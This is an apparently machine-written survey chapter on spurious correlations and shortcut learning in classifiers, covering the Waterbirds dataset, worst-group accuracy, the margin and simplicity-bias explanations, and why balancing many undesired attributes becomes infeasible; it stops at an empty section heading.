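# Controlling Spurious Correlations When Training Data Contain Many Undesired Attributes

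## Labels, undesired attributes and groups

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between the label a model must predict and a property of the input that should not determine that label. In photographs, for example, cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier trained on such photographs can score well by relying on the colour of the ground, but it will then mistake a cow in the desert for a camel. Bell and Wang (2024) describe a medical case in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. A network for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Both the token's position and the prevalence of pneumonia varied from hospital to hospital.

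Researchers have studied spurious correlations under many names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias, group robustness and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) observes that the communities using these terms share a goal but mostly cite only their own members. The terminology of group robustness suits data with several unwanted properties because its groups distinguish combinations of those properties.

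### The Waterbirds dataset

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset that most later work tests on. They started from CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, with a pixel-by-pixel mask of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background of either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background.

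The bird type is the label. The background is an undesired attribute: it goes with the label in training but should not decide the prediction. The bird itself, with its beak, feet and plumage, is the core feature, the part of the input that should decide. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one combination of values of the undesired attributes, so two bird types and two backgrounds give four groups. Annotations that record which undesired attributes each example has go by the name of group labels. For Waterbirds they cost nothing, since its makers chose the backgrounds, whereas for most data somebody has to add them by hand. *ExMap* (2024) lists the group sizes:

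| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

A rule that predicts "waterbird" whenever the image shows water, regardless of the bird, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, an accuracy of 95.0%, but wrong on every image in the two rare groups. When a model learns a rule like this, which relies on an undesired attribute, the rule is called a shortcut. Overall accuracy can obscure a failure even more, since a model that misclassified every waterbird on land and nothing else would score 98.8%.

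Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does little to stop a model from learning such rules. It adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over all training examples. Every image has the same weight in the average, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for only 1.2% of the total weight. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a common image network, until it classified all the training images correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in its worst group.

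### Worst-group accuracy

That second figure, accuracy in the group where the model does worst, is the field's usual measure. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still reports it as the primary result, alongside average accuracy. The two can change almost independently. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training early, they measured 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group. With a heavy penalty on large parameters, they measured 95.7% and 21.3%. Across the three versions, average accuracy varied by less than four points, while worst-group accuracy varied by more than fifty.

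Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. If only the proportions of the groups change, for example because the camera now points at a forest where ducks nest, worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on average accuracy. Average accuracy is then the sum over groups of q times that group's accuracy, where q is the group's new share of the data, and a weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged. The bound is not guaranteed under other shifts, such as the appearance of a species that the training set lacked or a change in a property that was not used to define the groups.

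The composition of the test set also matters. Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds in their validation and test sets so that they had enough rare cases to measure. The background rule described above would classify exactly half of that test set correctly. To report an average that reflects the original proportions, they weighted each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set.

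The Waterbirds validation set, used to choose models and settings, was rebalanced so that 133 of its 1,199 images show waterbirds on land. At the training proportions it would have had about 14, and a single bird would have shifted the group's accuracy by seven points. Few researchers can rebalance their data like this outside a laboratory exercise. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the skew in their validation data and found that choosing models and settings became unreliable. Results also depend on the details of training. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) measured a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% on Waterbirds with standard training and the same type of network that scored 60.0% in 2019. Comparisons between methods are therefore most informative within one study.

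### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the correlation comes from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation is steady enough to be useful for prediction. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply this causal test, which appeared in 12 (4%) of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang surveyed. The objection in 126 papers (44%) was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, in 104 (36%) that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28%) that it does harm, and in 53 (18%) that a human would not use it. Some papers contained more than one objection.

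Failure to generalise is a workable criterion only if a paper specifies which data the model should generalise to, since no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify this. Relevance also depends on what people want the model to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. A model can learn a shortcut from either of two kinds of correlation that the survey distinguishes. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, while others are created by data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

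In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much stricter view. They argue that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. With two labels, each should have probability 1/2 given any one word. "Amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it may be negated or sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues also worked out how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose that people collecting examples discard a fraction r of those in which a word appears with the less expected label. The probability of the expected label given the word then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds for r = 1/2. Collecting more examples in the same way does not lower this probability.

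*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines this proposal with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews and finds that a word can be informative about the label without being causal, and the reverse. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although swapping one dish for the other doesn't change a sentence's sentiment. Now suppose that "wasn't" appears in half of the positive reviews ("wasn't disappointing") and half of the negative ones ("wasn't great"). The word then carries no information about the label by itself, yet replacing it with "was" reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) raises a different objection to the strict view. It argues that the reasoning about single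 words applies equally to pairs and longer combinations, and that a dataset without any such correlation would have nothing left to learn.

The word "not" can be spuriously correlated with a label and still be needed to predict it. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers often wrote contradictions for these datasets by negating the first sentence, so "not" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes such words with two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing a feature changes the label, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example produces the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both. "Not" is high on necessity, because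 a reader can't tell whether "the differential will … grow" contradicts an earlier sentence without knowing if "not" fills the gap, but low on sufficiency, because plenty of sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

From here on, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between an undesired attribute and the label that may not hold where the model is used. This definition combines the generalisation sense of the term with a human judgement about what should decide the label, and involves no claim about causes. The judgement is unavoidable because two causal accounts of the world can produce identical training data but differ on which feature will stay reliable, as Alavi notes, citing earlier work.

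On this definition the link between "not" and contradiction is spurious, because its strength reflects the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. The rule "if 'not', then contradiction" is a shortcut, but the model still needs the word itself as part of a core feature that includes the words around it. A bird classifier's predictions can reasonably be made invariant to the background, but a language model made invariant to "not" would get sentences wrong. Joshi and colleagues found that removing such necessary features from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. Context in images can also be legitimate evidence, and people use it. According to *Spawrious* (2023), the harm arises when the attribute alone is enough to trigger a class whose object is not in the image.

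### From four groups to eight

Real data rarely have only one undesired attribute. Alavi added a second to the bird pictures, a semi-transparent stock-photo watermark. Its presence or absence matches the bird type in 90% of training images, while the background matches in 95%. Bird type, background and watermark now define eight groups, and each further yes/no attribute doubles that number. If the two attributes vary independently within each bird type, 855 of every 1,000 training images have the usual background and watermark status for their bird type, 95 differ only in the watermark's presence or absence, 45 differ only in background, and five differ in both. About one of those five is a waterbird.

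Standard training on these pictures gave 98.9% accuracy on data like the training set. For the two bird types combined, Alavi measured 97.3% accuracy when only the watermark was unusual and 91.9% when only the background was. With both unusual, accuracy fell to 66.5%, but someone who checked one attribute at a time would have seen only a modest drop.

Natural datasets can have even more attributes, and researchers often divide them into coarser groups. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not, with annotations for eight identities that a comment may mention, such as female, Muslim or black. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) follows the custom of scoring 16 subgroups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label. Using every combination of identities with each label would give 512 groups. A failure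 confined to comments that mention two identities together may not show up in the worst-group score for the 16 subgroups.

The example raises three questions. Why do models trained in the standard way learn to use the background and the watermark when the bird is in plain view? How does increasing the number of attributes affect a model and attempts to correct it? Which remedies work among those that give rare groups more weight, retrain part of the network, or edit the images?

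Each kind of evidence on these questions has limits. A proof can show exactly when a shortcut must appear or disappear, but only for a simplified model, usually a linear one, and the result may not hold for a deep network. In experiments with planted attributes such as the watermark, researchers can set the strength of each correlation and test every combination, but the attributes are cruder and less entangled than those in ordinary data. Photographs and text with naturally occurring attributes avoid that artificiality, though researchers can score only what someone has annotated, and their test sets may differ in more than the attribute of interest. For example, Joshi and colleagues tested one language model on two sets of sentence pairs in which the two sentences share most of their words but the second does not follow from the first. The model's accuracy was 56.2% on one set and 93.6%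 on the other. Tests of large pretrained models examine the systems people now use, but outsiders seldom know what data those systems learned from, so they can observe a shortcut in a model's answers without being able to trace it to a correlation in the data.

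## Mathematical analysis of why standard training uses undesired attributes

The bird in a Waterbirds photograph is enough to determine the label, so a classifier could fit the training set without using the background. To find out why standard training still produces classifiers that use it, researchers analyse models simple enough to solve exactly, mostly with one core feature and one undesired attribute. The explanation depends largely on whether the core feature always identifies the correct label or sometimes indicates the wrong one.

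### Noisy core features

In Alavi's model of the noisy case, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature points to the correct label with probability p and the attribute with probability ρ, and their errors are independent given the label. A linear classifier computes a score, the weighted sum of the features, and predicts its sign. By Bayes' rule, the best score is the sum of the features' log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for the core feature and log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the attribute, each with the sign of the label its feature points to. Alavi proved that logistic regression, the standard linear method, learns exactly this score given unlimited data.

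Suppose that the core feature is right in 90% of training examples and the background in 95%. Their log-odds are 2.2 and 2.9, so a classifier that combines them follows the background whenever the two disagree. They disagree in 14% of examples, with the background right in 9.5% and the core feature right in 4.5%. Ignoring the background would therefore lower accuracy on the training distribution from 95% to 90%. But the classifier that uses the background is wrong whenever the core feature is right and the background is misleading. If the core feature were more reliable than the background, the classifier would follow the core feature in every disagreement, and the background would affect only its confidence.

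More data from the same source would not remove this reliance, because the best predictor of the training labels uses the attribute. The harm depends on how easily a classifier can read each feature. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, model each feature as two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each value. They define a feature's separability m as the squared distance from the midpoint to either cloud's centre, relative to the clouds' spread. As the training correlation approaches 1, the predicted accuracy on examples with a reversed attribute approaches Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(m₁ + m₂)), where m₁ belongs to the core feature, m₂ to the attribute, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, the accuracy is 9%, and swapping the values gives 91%.

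Wang and colleagues also studied adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the training inputs chosen to maximize the classifier's loss. Earlier work had found that training on such inputs can increase reliance on spurious features. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, perturbations with a separate limit for each coordinate reduced this reliance when the spurious correlation was moderate. They also reduced it under a very strong correlation if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one.

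### Perfect core features and the largest margin

If the core feature always identifies the label, the attribute adds no information. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call such problems perception tasks and count Waterbirds among them. The log-odds argument therefore can't explain why a model would use the background in Waterbirds.

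Another explanation starts from the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)). An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, therefore keeps enlarging them even after the model classifies every training example correctly. Classification depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for linear models that can fit all the training labels, this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. An example's influence on the weights declines exponentially with its margin, so eventually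 only the examples closest to the boundary determine the direction.

Alavi's model gives a simple illustration. Let the core feature have size 1 and the attribute size 3, and let both always match the label in training, so that every example is y × (1, 3). The weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, give a margin of 1 and have length 1. The weights (0.1, 0.3) also give a margin of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, but their length is only 0.32. Gradient descent therefore tends towards weights proportional to (1, 3). With those weights an ordinary example has a margin of 1 + 9 = 10. If the attribute is reversed, the margin is 1 − 9 = −8 and the prediction is wrong, although the core feature is perfect. For a core feature of size a and an attribute of size b the margin is a² − b², so the larger feature controls the decision. (The contributions of several attributes add up in the same way.)

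This result requires an attribute that predicts the label for every training example. Suppose that the training set also contains one example of each label with the attribute reversed, y × (1, −3). The weights (0.1, 0.3) give these examples a margin of −0.8, and the shortest weights that satisfy both constraints are (1, 0), which ignore the attribute. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, noted that this happens however rare the exceptions are, as long as all four groups are present. Waterbirds contains all four, yet models trained on it still use the background, so the two-feature example is not a full explanation.

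### Statistical and geometric skews

Training time also matters. Soudry and colleagues showed that after t steps the loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically falls only as 1/log t. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first updates are close to a plain average over the training set. If an attribute of size B agrees with the label in a fraction p of examples, this average pushes the attribute's weight by (2p − 1)B, which is zero for balanced data and 0.9B at p = 0.95. Later steps have to correct the weight, but by then the gradients are small. Nagarajan and colleagues call the resulting failure a statistical skew.

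The two-feature problem with exceptions is simple to analyze with the loss e^(−margin), which behaves much like the logistic loss. The attribute's contribution to the score converges to ½ log(p/(1 − p)), or 1.47 for p = 0.95, while the core feature's contribution keeps growing like log t. A classifier trained long enough will therefore classify the reversed examples correctly, but an attribute several times stronger than in training could still change its prediction.

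Nagarajan and colleagues tested this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, one with the attribute matching the label and one with it reversed, then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicating points does not change the maximum-margin boundary, but networks trained on the imbalanced data were still more vulnerable to changes in the attribute than those trained on the balanced data. The result held for handwritten digits with an extra on-or-off channel and for photographs with a coloured line.

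A geometric skew persists even with unlimited training. Real core features have many dimensions, and some examples are harder to classify than others. On digits and photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the maximum-margin weight vector gets longer as the training set grows, perhaps because a larger set includes harder examples. Fitting only the few exceptions, which the attribute would misclassify, therefore takes a much shorter weight vector than fitting the whole training set. A classifier that uses the attribute for the majority, and the core features only as much as the exceptions require, has a shorter weight vector than a classifier that uses the core features for every example.

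Let r be the length of the core-feature weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the length needed for all examples. For an attribute with values ±1, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. At r = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the attribute lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −0.6. The upper bound falls to zero as r approaches 1.

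These theorems assume a core feature that perfectly predicts the label and whose distribution never changes, a two-valued attribute that is independent of the core feature given the label, and inputs in which the two occupy separate coordinates. Under these assumptions, linear classifiers use the attribute only if one of the skews is present. The proof assumes the observed growth of the weight vector rather than deriving it.

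### Overparameterised models and memorisation

An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. It can therefore memorise examples by fitting incidental details that do not help with new inputs. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) compares how much memorisation different solutions require. Suppose that, among 1,000 training examples, the undesired attribute predicts the wrong label for 50 and a noisy core feature predicts the wrong label for 200. A classifier must then memorise 50 examples if it uses the attribute and 200 if it uses the core feature. Each memorised example lengthens the weight vector, and the maximum-margin solution is the one with the shortest weight vector, so it uses the attribute.

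Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models whose inputs contain a noisy core feature, an undesired attribute with much less noise, and N coordinates of pure noise. If at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the correlation and N is large enough, the worst-group error is at least two thirds. Without the noise coordinates, memorisation is impossible, and training that gives each group equal total weight brings the worst-group error below one quarter.

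They found the same pattern in images, again with equal weight for each group. CelebA contains celebrity photographs labeled as blond or not blond, with gender as the undesired attribute. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on this dataset, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%, despite their lower average error. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted all the training data. Larger models did no worse than smaller ones in simulations where the groups were equal in size or noise replaced the attribute. Without the equal weighting, both small and large models had high worst-group error, so size is not the whole explanation.

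The core feature in this analysis is noisy, so even the best predictor would use the attribute. Puli and colleagues removed both this noise and the overparameterisation. In their simulation, a perfectly predictive core feature has size 1, an attribute that agrees with the label 90% of the time has size 10, and the other 298 coordinates are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, more than three per parameter. The model fitted every training example, but its accuracy stayed below 50% on test data where the attribute agreed with the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. Early in training, it correctly classified about 90% of new examples that followed the correlation and about 30% of exceptions.

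The model classified the majority by the attribute and fitted the exceptions through noise. To show why this is possible, their proof sets the weights on the noise coordinates to the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The exceptions' margins then grow in proportion to the number of noise coordinates, d, while the other examples' margins shift only by an amount of order √d, in either direction. With enough noise coordinates, a large enough attribute and exceptions making up less than a tenth of the data, a solution of this type has a shorter weight vector than any that depends mainly on the core feature. In *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (Puli, 2024), a two-layer neural network fails in the same way.

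Puli and colleagues proposed a remedy that follows from the diagnosis. A perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas an attribute raises some margins and lowers others. They proved that if a linear model in this problem has fewer parameters than examples and gives all of them an equal margin, it must use the core feature alone. They therefore tested loss functions that stop rewarding a margin once it passes a threshold. One of them, spectral decoupling, comes from earlier work and simply adds a penalty on the square of the model's output. Its worst-group accuracies, in per cent, compare with standard training as follows:

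| Training | Labels used to choose settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Group labels | 70.8 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | Group labels | 80.5 | 81.4 | 69.9 |
| Standard | Class labels only | 69.1 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | Class labels only | 78.7 | 70.3 | 67.8 |

The gains are consistent, though each figure averages only two runs. The theorem does not cover them, because the networks have more parameters than examples, so many different solutions can give equal margins. The argument for equal margins also does not apply to noisy core features, which cannot produce equal margins without memorisation.

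Puli and colleagues also found that the worst-group accuracy of standard training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). They suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing, which has a similar effect to their remedy. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) likewise reports a benefit from large learning rates in tasks with a fully informative core feature.

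### Simplicity bias

The arguments so far treat the core feature and the attribute as equally simple, differing only in size or noise. But recognising a bird takes a more complicated function of the pixels than recognising blue water. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. In their theoretical example, one coordinate separates the classes perfectly with a single cut. A second also separates them perfectly but needs two cuts, because one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely almost entirely on the single-cut coordinate, even if that coordinate separates the classes by a much smaller distance.

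They then placed an image of a handwritten 0 above every car image and a 1 above every truck image. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and replacing the vehicle at random had no effect on their predictions. One of the architectures classified the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. In another test, the simple feature was only 95% accurate, while several complex features were each perfect. The networks still used the simple feature and stayed at about 95% accuracy, although they reached 100% once it was removed.

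Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes early training but doesn't explain why networks fail to learn a more predictive feature later. It also doesn't explain their simulation, in which both features are linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes later training. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input is informative by itself. A third input agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of cases. In a two-layer network, the weights on this third input grow exponentially fast. Most examples soon have large margins, so the gradients shrink and the network makes little progress on the core feature. If λ is small enough (it must shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d increases), accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the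 exceptions. This happens with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn the core feature if the third input were absent.

When exceptions make up a constant share of the data, as in Waterbirds, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence that the network instead eventually learns the core feature in a separate set of neurons but does not forget the attribute. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a linear approximation of network training and also finds that the network initially learns the attribute faster than the core feature when the attribute is both frequent and the stronger of the two.

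### Regularisation and weak correlations

Maximum-margin solutions use the attribute because it allows smaller weights. Regularisation, an explicit penalty on large weights, can also make a model use the attribute. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression, which predicts a number by minimising squared error, on data whose labels depend only on the core features and random noise. The paper measures reliance on the attribute by replacing the object in an input with an unrelated one, such as a boat on a blue background with a truck, and calculating how much the model's output still varies with the original label.

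Bombari and Mondelli proved that without a penalty, reliance on the attribute is zero on average. A penalty creates reliance because spreading weight over two correlated features can reduce the sum of squared weights. For example, suppose a core feature with a true weight of 1 and an attribute with a true weight of 0 have a correlation of 0.9. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights and unlimited data, the fitted weights are 0.725 and 0.225. They also proved that the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training set is in a range where strengthening the penalty increases reliance. Tuning for ordinary accuracy therefore leaves some reliance. In a model with random features, they found that overparameterisation acts like an additional penalty.

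Classification results can show the opposite. In overparameterised models trained with equal weight for each group, Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty lowered worst-group error but raised average error. One likely reason is that the penalty makes memorisation harder. The exceptions then keep a high loss, which pushes the model towards features that work for them too. In Puli's simulation, which had no such weighting, a slight penalty raised test accuracy to about 50% but left the model dependent on the attribute.

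*Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) shows that an attribute can do harm even if most examples lack it. Mulchandani and Kim trained a gender classifier on CelebA faces, with eyeglasses on 10% of the men and none of the women. It was much less accurate on women with eyeglasses than a classifier whose training set contained no eyeglasses. The log-odds argument makes this less surprising, because although eyeglasses are uninformative about most of the men, everyone who wears them in this training set is male.

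A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the two-feature models. Mulchandani and Kim drew a line through 100 training images of one class, then measured how often the network misclassified images of another class as that class when they contained the same line. The line had little or no effect when the 100 images were those whose core features were easiest to learn, but the network relied heavily on it when they were those whose core features were hardest to learn. The line was equally correlated with the label in both cases, so the strength of an attribute's correlation with the label does not alone determine how much a network will use it.

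### Limits of the simple models

Most of these analyses assign each feature its own coordinate and a known size, noise level or complexity. A photograph has no coordinate for "bird" or "water", and nobody can read these values off its pixels. The theory can explain a shortcut after researchers have found it, but gives little basis for predicting which of a photograph's many attributes a new network will use.

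The results also depend on the training procedure. Soudry and colleagues point out that convergence to the maximum-margin separator is specific to gradient descent, and that using an adaptive method such as Adam changes the outcome. Puli and colleagues, who used Adam in their image and text experiments, cite later proofs of a similar tendency for Adam. Convergence is also logarithmically slow, and real training stops after a finite time. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains failures under spurious correlations even in the simplest tasks, and they expect further mechanisms in deep networks.

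A linear model receives the core feature as an input and only has to learn its weight, whereas a deep network must first learn to compute the feature from pixels. A network that misclassifies a waterbird on land may never have learned to represent the bird, or it may represent the bird well but give the background more weight. Either could explain the insensitivity to vehicles that Shah and colleagues observed, since they measured the networks' outputs. Last-layer retraining, which keeps a network's features and refits only the final classifier, can help only if the network already represents the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that this assumption still lacks a theoretical justification.

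## Why balancing every combination of attributes becomes infeasible

With one undesired yes/no attribute and two labels, giving all four groups the same number of examples removes the attribute's correlation with the label. Controlling several attributes this way requires the same number of examples for every combination of attributes and label. With k yes/no attributes there are 2^(k+1) such groups, and the rarest ones shrink much faster than the number of groups grows.

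### How quickly the groups empty

Suppose the two labels are equally common and each attribute agrees with the label in 95% of examples, independently of the other attributes. An example then disagrees with its label on all k attributes with probability 0.05^k. The table applies this to a million training examples. The "balanced subset" is what remains after discarding examples until every group is the same size as the rarest one. The last column shows the group size if collectors could spread the million examples evenly across groups.

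| Attributes (k) | Groups | Share disagreeing on all attributes | Such examples in a million | Balanced subset | Examples per group if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25% | 2,500 | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.0125% | 125 | 1,000 | 62,500 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.000625% | 6 | 100 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 2,048 | about 0 | 0 | 0 | 488 |
| 20 | 2,097,152 | about 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

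Each additional attribute makes the rarest combination 20 times rarer and the balanced subset ten times smaller. With four attributes, only about 100 of the million examples remain, roughly three per group. Giving rare examples more weight avoids discarding the rest, but each of the six rarest would have to count as much as 19⁴ = 130,321 examples from the most common groups, and a large network can memorise six images.

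Collecting more data of the same kind helps little, because nearly all of it falls into the same small fraction of groups. With 20 attributes, at most four disagree with the label in 99.7% of examples, and these examples occupy only 0.6% of the groups. Even if the examples were spread evenly, there would be only about one for every two groups.

Real attributes are seldom independent. If two of them tend to deviate together, examples that deviate on both are more common than in the table, and if one rules out the other, some groups cannot exist. NICO++, an image dataset used in *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024), has up to 360 groups, and its training set contains no images for some of them.

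### Labelling the attributes and finding the worst subgroup

Balancing also requires group labels. The number of annotations grows only in proportion to k, so 20 attributes and a million images require 20 million judgements. Finding the rare combinations takes more work. At the rates in the table, annotators would have to check an average of 160,000 random images to find one that disagrees with its label on all four attributes, and 16 million to collect 100 of them for a test set. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) point out in *ZIN* that annotation may also be impossible, because people may not know in advance which spurious features their data contain.

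Even with complete annotations, finding the subgroup where a model performs worst is a hard search problem. A subgroup does not have to specify every attribute. For example, a model might fail on all watermarked waterbirds, regardless of background. A subgroup can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, so 20 attributes define 3²⁰ subgroups, about 3.5 billion.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied this search in the context of discrimination in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They imagine a population in which race and gender are independent and evenly split, and a classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women. Checking one attribute at a time would reveal no disparity, because the classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race, yet it accepts none of the black women.

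Kearns and colleagues separate the statistical problem from the computational one. Estimating 2^d rates for d attributes, each to within an error ε, takes a number of examples proportional only to d/ε². This is consistent with the table above because their definition of unfairness multiplies a subgroup's discrepancy by its share of the population. A 50-point gap in a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of the population counts as only 0.0005. Worst-group accuracy is not weighted by group size, so measuring it still requires enough examples in every group.

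The computational problem is harder. If a classifier accepts members of some subgroup unusually often, then membership helps to predict the classifier's decisions. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding such a subgroup is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing whenever the permitted class contains such a rule, without assuming that any rule fits the data perfectly. Under standard complexity assumptions, no algorithm can always solve this problem in polynomial time, even for subgroups defined by simple combinations of yes/no attributes. The result also covers differences in false positive rates, the error rates among examples with a negative label.

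This is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often work on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used fast regressions to search for unfair subgroups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime, and trained classifiers with similar false positive rates across the subgroups. But *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that the search can remain hard even when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution, and offers a method with guarantees only for a restricted class of subgroups. A heuristic search may therefore find no unfair subgroup even when one exists.

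### The same problem in causal inference

Statisticians face a similar obstacle when they estimate the effect of a treatment from records instead of an experiment. They compare treated and untreated people who have the same covariates, such as age, income and medical history. The comparison needs overlap, which means that every combination of covariates includes both treated and untreated people. Strict overlap requires the probability of treatment to stay between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero, whatever the covariates. Balancing a label against undesired attributes needs the same condition, with the label in place of the treatment and the attributes in place of the covariates.

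Adjusting for more covariates makes it less likely that an important one is missing. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that it also makes overlap less plausible, because the treatment becomes more predictable. In the example with 95% agreement, if all the attributes point to the same label, the other label has a probability of 1 in 20 with one attribute but only 1 in 130,322 with four.

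*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves that strict overlap limits how much treated and untreated people can differ on average. If there are p covariates and they are not too strongly correlated, the average difference between the two groups' covariate means is at most a constant divided by √p. With η = 0.1, treatment groups of equal size and independent yes/no covariates, the limit is 1.33/√p, which is 13 percentage points for 100 covariates and 1.3 points for 10,000. Strict overlap with many covariates therefore requires data that are already close to balanced on average.

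A common response to poor overlap is trimming, which discards the examples whose covariates nearly determine the treatment. D'Amour and colleagues proved that trimming can keep at most (1 − a)/η of the data, where a is the accuracy of the best possible prediction of treatment from the covariates and η is the minimum probability each treatment must have in the examples kept. Here, the attributes are the covariates and the label is the treatment. If three attributes each independently agree with the label 95% of the time, their majority vote is right in 99.3% of examples. Requiring both labels to have a probability of at least 5% would then leave no more than 14.5% of the data. The remaining data would also represent a different population from the original.

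The bound is much weaker when a few underlying factors produce most of the variation in the covariates. For instance, a hundred properties of an X-ray may all reflect which hospital took it. D'Amour and colleagues also show that overlap is easier to achieve if a small summary contains all the information the covariates carry about the treatment, since overlap in the summary is then enough.

### Balancing attributes singly or jointly

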